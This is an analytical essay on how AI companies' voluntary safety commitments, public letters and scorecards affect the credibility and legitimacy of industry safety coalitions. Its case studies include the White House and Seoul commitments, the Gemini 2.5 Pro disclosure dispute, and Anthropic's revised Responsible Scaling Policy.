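# How AI developers' public statements and disagreements affect safety coalitions

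## What makes a safety promise believable, and why coalitions depend on it

In late July 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and dozens of other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict AI models that anyone can download and modify. Four days after the letter appeared, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including senior Meta staff, asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI also endorsed that aim.

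The two positions may be compatible, since a government could leave open models alone and still prepare to slow the most advanced research. But outsiders cannot tell from a signature what a company will do once slowing down becomes expensive. OpenAI's endorsement, as reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), amounted to saying that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Rivals have to judge how far to trust such statements when deciding whether to slow their own research, as do legislators when deciding whether to leave safety to the companies.

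Much of AI safety rests on promises of this sort. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, publicly promise to test their systems or to hold back a model they judge too dangerous. A promise that no law requires is a voluntary commitment. Some developers also want to act together in a safety coalition, a group of developers, with or without governments and outside bodies, that agrees on shared safety measures or limits. One possible limit is pacing, which means limiting how fast model capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

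A coalition asks each member to give something up, relying on what the others say they will do. It therefore depends on credibility, the extent to which members' statements give others good reason to expect them to act as they say. It also depends on legitimacy, which is whether those it affects, including non-members, accept its right to set rules.

How a developer releases a model affects what it can promise. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and, with enough computing power, run and modify the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or that of a licensed provider. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model, so it can promise to do these things and can also break the promise. A company that has published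 its weights has lost that control, as the signers of the July letter conceded, but outsiders can test many of its claims about the model themselves.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. It may be true, but a listener learns little from it, because a developer that fears a disaster and one that only wants good press will both say that they take safety seriously. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice a sincere party would find worthwhile and an insincere one mostly would not.

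Much of the theory of such signals comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat or a promise believable (Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*). A leader can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, that is gone whether or not the troops fight. Or a leader can tie hands, by making a pledge in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. A leader who ties hands loses nothing as long as they keep the pledge. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Developers face a similar trade-off, because a company that binds itself tightly is stuck with its promise if circumstances change.

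Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos Preview is a recent case of sinking costs. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page report on the model but declined to release the model to the public, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic cannot recover the sales it gave up in those months, whatever it does later. It is less clear how much this revealed about the company's motives. A limited release to chosen partners can be good business, and calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, so a developer with no interest in safety might have found the same course attractive.

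OpenAI's 2018 pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did is a good example of tied hands. Making the pledge required no immediate sacrifice, but OpenAI's reputation would suffer if the occasion arose and it kept racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the pledge as a step that a company can take against a harmful race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper also warns that an unclear agreement leaves no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. The pledge has this weakness, because OpenAI itself would presumably judge whether a rival was "value-aligned" and close enough to succeeding. A public promise ties a company's hands only if outsiders can recognise a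 breach and penalise the company for it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone challenges the promise. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the sender can recoup them by doing what it promised. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these categories to AI. Its example of an installment cost is verification that a developer must sustain year after year. Its example of a reducible cost is investment in models whose workings people can interpret, which may recoup its cost later. Quek points out that a sender may stop paying installment costs, which weakens them as a signal.

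Quek also ran experiments on how people judge each kind of signal. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only high costs made signals more credible. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments concerned signals between states, so they are only suggestive for companies, but they give a developer reason to doubt that a series of small gestures will build trust.

A short calculation shows why the cost matters so much. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that an observer gives a developer a 50% chance of being sincere. The alternative is a strategic developer, one that keeps a promise only while keeping it pays. Suppose further that 95% of sincere developers would issue a certain safety statement, and so would 80% of strategic ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer which issues the statement is sincere is

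0.50 × 0.95 / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The statement has moved the observer by four points. If 70% of sincere developers would perform an act but only 15% of strategic ones would, the same formula gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.075), or about an 82% chance that a developer who performs it is sincere. It would take nine independent statements of the first kind to move the observer as far, and statements from one press office are not independent.

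With these numbers, refusing to make the statement is more informative than making it. Only 5% of sincere developers would refuse, compared with 20% of strategic ones, so a refusal lowers the probability that a developer is sincere from 50% to 20%. This is one reason companies sign so many letters. They gain little by signing, but they fear what others would infer if they didn't.

The result depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who gives the developer a 10% chance of being sincere raises that to 12% after the statement and to 34% after the sacrifice. Two people can therefore watch the same company make a sacrifice, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to trust it.

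The amount a developer spends on safety matters less than whether a sincere developer would be more willing to spend it than a strategic one. A very rich company can spend a billion dollars on a safety institute to improve its image, and if strategic companies would do so as readily as sincere ones, the spending isn't evidence of sincerity. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for a related problem, how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the act behind it. Withholding a model from sale is hard to fake because customers would notice, but a developer can easily fake a claim of thorough private testing unless outsiders can check it.

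Even a signal that nobody could fake may become unreliable over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes two difficulties that also apply to companies. First, a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a developer could gain from breaking its word once its models are far more capable. Second, the staff who made a promise may leave, or come to want different things as power comes within reach. The 82% in the calculation is the chance that a developer was sincere when it acted, but a coalition partner needs to know how the developer will behave in two years.

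### When slowing down pays

A developer that sincerely wants to slow down may still refuse if it expects its rivals to race. Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Taking care takes time and money. When the largest rewards go to whoever is first, one company's shortcuts push the others to take shortcuts too.

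They analyse the problem with a simple game between two developers. The version here uses payoffs invented for illustration, and each entry is what one developer gets.

| | The other developer slows | The other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| This developer races | 3 | 2 |

Slowing together is best. Slowing alone is worst, because the rival takes the market and the danger remains. Let *p* be the probability that this developer gives to the other one slowing. Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperating is that the expected value of slowing exceeds the expected value of racing:

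4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 3*p* > 2, so slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. No player wants to cheat a partner who is sure to cooperate, but cooperation fails if the partners doubt one another enough.

Talk alone does not easily remove the doubt, because a developer that has already decided to race gets 3 rather than 2 if the other slows, and so has every reason to promise to slow too. To extend the earlier calculation, suppose that sincere developers keep a promise to slow 90% of the time and strategic ones 30% of the time. After a statement alone, the chance that the other developer really slows is about 0.63, which is below the threshold at which slowing becomes the better choice. After an act that requires a real sacrifice,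 the chance is about 0.79, which is above the threshold, so the agreement in this example depends on whether the partner has taken such an act.

Public statements still have some use. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation may never start unless the parties know that they share a concern, and know that the others know it. A joint statement can establish this. Rivals who had each assumed that the others would race whatever happened can learn from it that they are in a stag hunt.

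The more members a coalition has, the more each must trust the others. Suppose a developer has four partners, and a single one racing would spoil the agreement for everyone else. If the developer trusts each partner at 0.9 and they decide independently, the chance that all four comply is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.66, which is slightly too low. With three partners the chance would be 0.73, which is enough. With ten, the developer would need to trust each at about 0.96. In practice partners watch one another, so their choices are not independent. This helps if each holds firm because the others do, but one visible defection can also lead the rest to defect. Askell and colleagues describe spirals in which one company shows that it trusts another less, giving the other reason to trust it less in return. They see some strategic value in forgiveness for this reason, and warn against needlessly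 hostile rhetoric between developers.

More trust doesn't help if the payoff for racing is too high. Suppose that racing against a slower rival has a payoff of 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the two companies are so close that a few months' lead would decide the market. Slowing is then the better choice only if 4*p* > 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which would require *p* to exceed 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so a developer would do better by betraying its partner even if it were certain of that partner's good faith. Askell and colleagues expect close competition at the front to push payoffs in this direction.

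The remedy in that case is to change the payoffs. If a company that races incurs a penalty of 1.5, whatever its rival does, racing is worth 3.5 against a slower rival and 0.5 against another racer. The threshold drops to 1/2, and the developer with four partners at 0.9 now does better by slowing. A penalty of 1 or less would not change its choice, and a penalty of 1.5 that applied only to racing against a partner who had slowed would leave the threshold at 0.8. A coalition can also reduce the harm of slowing alone. In the original game, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A coalition might do this by letting members resume as soon as another member starts racing, so that a company which slows in good faith loses weeks instead of its place in the market.

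Experience in other industries suggests that penalties work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two US self-regulation schemes: Responsible Care, run by chemical companies, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the federal nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

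The game leaves out a lot. Developers choose how much to invest in safety, and they may fall short without meaning to. They also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond to a betrayal in the next round. But Askell and colleagues caution that if progress becomes very fast, the contest starts to look like a single round, and the threat of retaliation deters much less. This concern has become more pressing since 2019.

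### Who may decide

A coalition can be credible, meaning its members will do what they say, without being legitimate, meaning the decision is theirs to make. A disciplined price-fixing cartel is one example. The payoff table would describe it fairly well, since each firm gains if all hold back and each fears being the only one to do so. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective action problem, one that hurts companies and benefits their customers, and antitrust law protects that kind of competition. They see a race to the bottom on safety differently because it harms the public too. The case for letting rivals agree to slow down therefore rests on a claim about danger to other people, and those people can reasonably ask for a say in judging whether the claim is true.

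Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of this in July 2026, when he said he wanted any slowdown to happen "in a way that does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" and without the feel of collusion among the leading companies (AFP, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the companies they regulate, often by shutting out competitors. Altman was describing how a slowdown would feel, but whether it would be capture depends on who writes the limits and who has to follow them.

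Companies can claim authority over safety without others accepting it. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety-related documents from three large developers of generative AI. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments and left unclear who was accountable. They argue that this language presents the companies as stewards of AI while limiting outside oversight. Their study is an interpretation of texts, so it cannot show how many readers the companies have persuaded.

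Legitimacy also affects the game, because a developer outside the coalition will not follow rules it regards as a trick to keep it behind. Members then face a rival that races while they slow, which is the worst outcome in the table. This weakens the case for slowing, even among companies that trust one another completely.

Suspicion of this kind is often partly right, because sincere and self-interested parties regularly support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South argued publicly for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers also wanted the bans, which closed their legal competitors for a day.

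A limit on open-weight models could attract a similar alliance. Some supporters would sincerely fear misuse, and companies that sell closed models would lose a cheap competitor. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell closed models, were missing from the July letter when it first appeared. Their absence did not show that they wanted limits. OpenAI and Google later signed, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that Anthropic, which did not sign, has said it never advocated a ban. Opposition to limits has its own bootleggers. Nvidia, which sells the chips on which many of these models run, signed the July letter alongside Mozilla, which has championed open software for decades.

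A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drinking no matter who profited from them, and a limit on AI development should be judged by its effects. But self-interest makes a company's support weaker evidence of its sincerity. Sincere and strategic developers would both back a rule that handicaps their competitors, so an observer who thought a company 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate only to about 54% when it backs such a rule. A closed-model developer gives stronger evidence by accepting outside inspection of its unreleased systems, as does an open-model developer that agrees to withhold its weights until outside testers have finished their work.

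## The 2023 White House commitments and the scorecards that followed

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make the same safety promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. They faced no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no system for checking whether they kept them.

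Every signatory made essentially the same eight commitments, whatever its business. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored all 16 companies on them. The table gives the average score for each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe new models for dangerous abilities and flaws | 35% |
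| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
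| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Social benefit | Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and help the public understand it | 35% |

The July promises applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. Read literally, this let a company that trailed its rivals keep releasing models that the promises did not cover. When the second group signed, the White House changed the test to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This covered any company's new best model, however far it was behind the leaders. Neither version covered a model weaker than one the company already sold, even if far more people would use it.

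### How the study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taken word for word from the White House document, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each. They accepted only evidence that the company had published by the end of 2024, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company scored 0 on an indicator if its documents fell short or if the researchers found none.

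Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had assigned points at random at about the final average rate. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For instance, a commitment to "protecting children" could refer to what a model generates or to which children use it.

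The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing practices.

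Even the 53.3% average is somewhat inflated. Most companies got full marks for provenance, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies scored lowest on weight security, but the paper reports their average inconsistently, as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets 0% in one place and 100% in another. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0%, including Meta and Nvidia. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, but that does not explain its score, because the commitment covered unreleased weights, which every developer has until release.

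The zeros do not show that these companies guarded their weights badly, because a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would score the same as a company with none. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, and silence is easiest to defend on security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company publicly satisfied each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

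The method could also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. They were still stricter than the companies. Salesforce counted its rewards for finding security flaws towards its commitments, but got no point for them because it had not said that they covered its AI systems.

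The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can confirm, which is narrower than how well the companies behaved. Coalition partners need that confirmation to recognise a breach, but even two careful readers using the same rubric often disagreed. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future commitments publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each one.

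### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more specific than the White House commitments. The signatories included Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), as well as most of the large American developers. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

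Each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. But each had promised a document by a set date, so anyone could see whether a company had missed the deadline.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It includes frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and one from Magic, which was not an original signatory. By December 2025 only twelve companies in all had published a framework, so at least five of the original signatories had not. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026.

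The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so any of the missing companies that made no such model could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about. That argument is awkward for a company that signed a list of frontier commitments and presents itself as a rival to the leaders. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they broke no promise made at Seoul.

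The frameworks that companies did publish leave much unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

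Stelling and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often do not make clear who has the final say. Outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. The researchers also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes.

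### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone, without publishing anything about its safety tests. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025), which put it within the scope of the White House commitments on either wording. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

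About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report appeared in late June.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the release.

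Both sides can find support in the Seoul text. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain how governments were involved in the assessment, if at all. Google had at first declined to say whether the British institute was involved. But the text gives no deadline for reporting on a particular model and does not define deployment. It asks companies to share sensitive details with their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

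Google's defence is still weak. A free release exposes the public to a model's risks whatever the company calls it, so labelling the model "experimental" does not justify delaying the safety information. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose who the outside testers were and when they did the testing. Those changes would have prevented most of the dispute.

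Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a better case than Google, because both sets of commitments covered only the most capable models and OpenAI already offered stronger ones than GPT-4.1.

The episode brought Google some bad publicity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out a stricter idea of accountability, in which outsiders can see what a company does, the company must justify itself before a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. The lawmakers could write a letter and Google could answer with a press statement, but nobody could order Google to publish earlier or penalise it for being late. Rost judges that frontier developers' voluntary commitments fail four of six criteria, including accountability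 and legitimacy, because the companies define the risks, run the tests and interpret the results. These are one analyst's judgements, and Rost also credits the developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

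| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies got a lower grade than in December and only Meta got a higher one. Some of these changes may mean little, because OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel, so some of the differences may come from changes in the grading.

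The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's rewritten commitment drew the sharpest criticism. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Even a sincere developer might prefer such a condition to the risk of slowing down alone, but if every company waits for the others, the pledges give none of them a reason to expect restraint.

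The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the graders share the institute's worries. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully. That indicator probably made little difference, since Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed and it still got a D in the relevant domain. But the institute keeps each grader's scores confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much a few severe graders affected the results.

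The ranking is more reliable than the grades. Whether Anthropic's record merits a C+ or a B depends on how much safety one thinks the technology requires, and the graders have strong views on that question. The order at the top does not seem to depend on those views, since Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the first three places. However, both scorecards rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they favour companies that document their work well.

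### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models. It said its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls their uses require. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

The first objection is fair for a few of the indicators. One measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data), which a developer that releases its weights can hardly promise. Four more use safety benchmarks, which test only the model and don't count controls that a bank or hospital might add later. But customers don't have to add any controls, so the behaviour of the model as released still matters. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and each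 got a C- in the domain that contains these five indicators, while Mistral got an F.

Even a B-, the best grade any company received in that domain, would have raised Mistral's overall score, an average of six grades, by at most half a point, to no more than a D-. Mistral also failed in risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, where most of the indicators are unrelated to how a company releases its models. An open-weight developer can test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect whistleblowers and publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Meta published its framework while its main models were still open-weight.

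Mistral's complaint about closed doors is stronger, and the index supports it. The graders found that almost no company, including the leaders, gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and the institute admits it has to assume that official company reports are truthful. Outsiders can check an open-weight model themselves, but only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

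## Anthropic's rewritten pause commitment and the laws that bind published promises

Anthropic's pause commitment was the first of its kind, and its rewriting drew the index graders' sharpest criticism. Anthropic published the commitment in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It required stronger protection against misuse and theft for more capable models. If that protection did not keep up with a model's capabilities, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

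The policy also explained how a pause would start. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger slightly below the capability level it was worried about. If a model triggered them before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, it would resume training only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

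The 2023 text made little allowance for what rivals did. A footnote said that dangerous models at other companies would not justify Anthropic having them too. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. A footnote in the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. But the opening page still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

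Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps Anthropic's existing protections. Stronger ones, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

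Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

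The company has since softened the change a little. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and called this a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Any company is free to pause, so the addition promised nothing. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This describes an attitude, so outsiders could never show that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

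### The case for dropping the promise, and against

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, mainly the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standard alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called it "currently not possible".

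Anthropic's tests had also proved less decisive than it expected. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it still could not show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

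Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the old policy created bad incentives. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is a serious problem, but Anthropic could have addressed it by letting somebody outside the company make the finding instead of dropping the pause. Version 3.0 takes a small step in that direction by providing for outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out that the review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

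Critics reply that a promise was never a constraint if the company drops it when it starts to bind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The timing supports the critics, because Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company therefore withdrew the promise just as it was beginning to see how much keeping it would require. Karnofsky answers that a change at the last possible moment would have looked much worse.

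The old policy did constrain Anthropic at times. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a model because it could no longer show that the model was safe, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. But by the company's own account it did this at reasonable cost, so a strategic developer might have done the same. Anthropic's record under the old policy is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if safety became very expensive.

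The two sides also disagree about what a lone pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled danger and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects that, with such ambiguous evidence, most people would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He adds that some companies close behind would have seen an opportunity. No leading developer has tried it, so both views are guesses. Karnofsky's seems more likely for a pause based on disputed test results, and less likely for one that followed a serious accident.

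### Withdrawn, broken and conditional promises

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is different from breaking it. A company breaks a promise when the situation the promise covers arises and the company does not do what it said. By Anthropic's account, it had never reached the point where the old policy required a pause, and every version of the policy allowed for revisions.

But Anthropic had encouraged people to think the promise was firmer than it was. Its 2023 announcement said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy summary in its statement for that year's UK AI summit also included no exception for rivals. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the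 move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

Several other developers already had conditions of this kind. In its 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

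METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two looser clauses. One allowed Google DeepMind to accept its security for a dangerous model as adequate if it matched what other developers applied to similar models, so two companies with equally weak security could each use the other to justify it. The other was Meta's promise to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. Read literally, that promise no longer applies once a rival's model enables the same attack. Anthropic rejected that reasoning in its 2023 footnote. Microsoft's promise to pause, as METR quotes it, does not mention rivals.

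A conditional promise can be enough to make a coalition work. In the stag hunt described earlier, each member only needs to promise to slow down if the others do. But it is hard to know whether the others are slowing down.

Anthropic's version of the promise requires "strong evidence" about all competitors with highly capable models. The company judges that evidence itself, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. A single secretive rival could therefore keep the promise from ever taking effect, even if every other developer behaved well. If all companies adopted the same wording, each could wait for the others to prove themselves first. The promise to delay when clearly ahead would break that deadlock, but not when the leading developers are close together, which is when a race is most dangerous.

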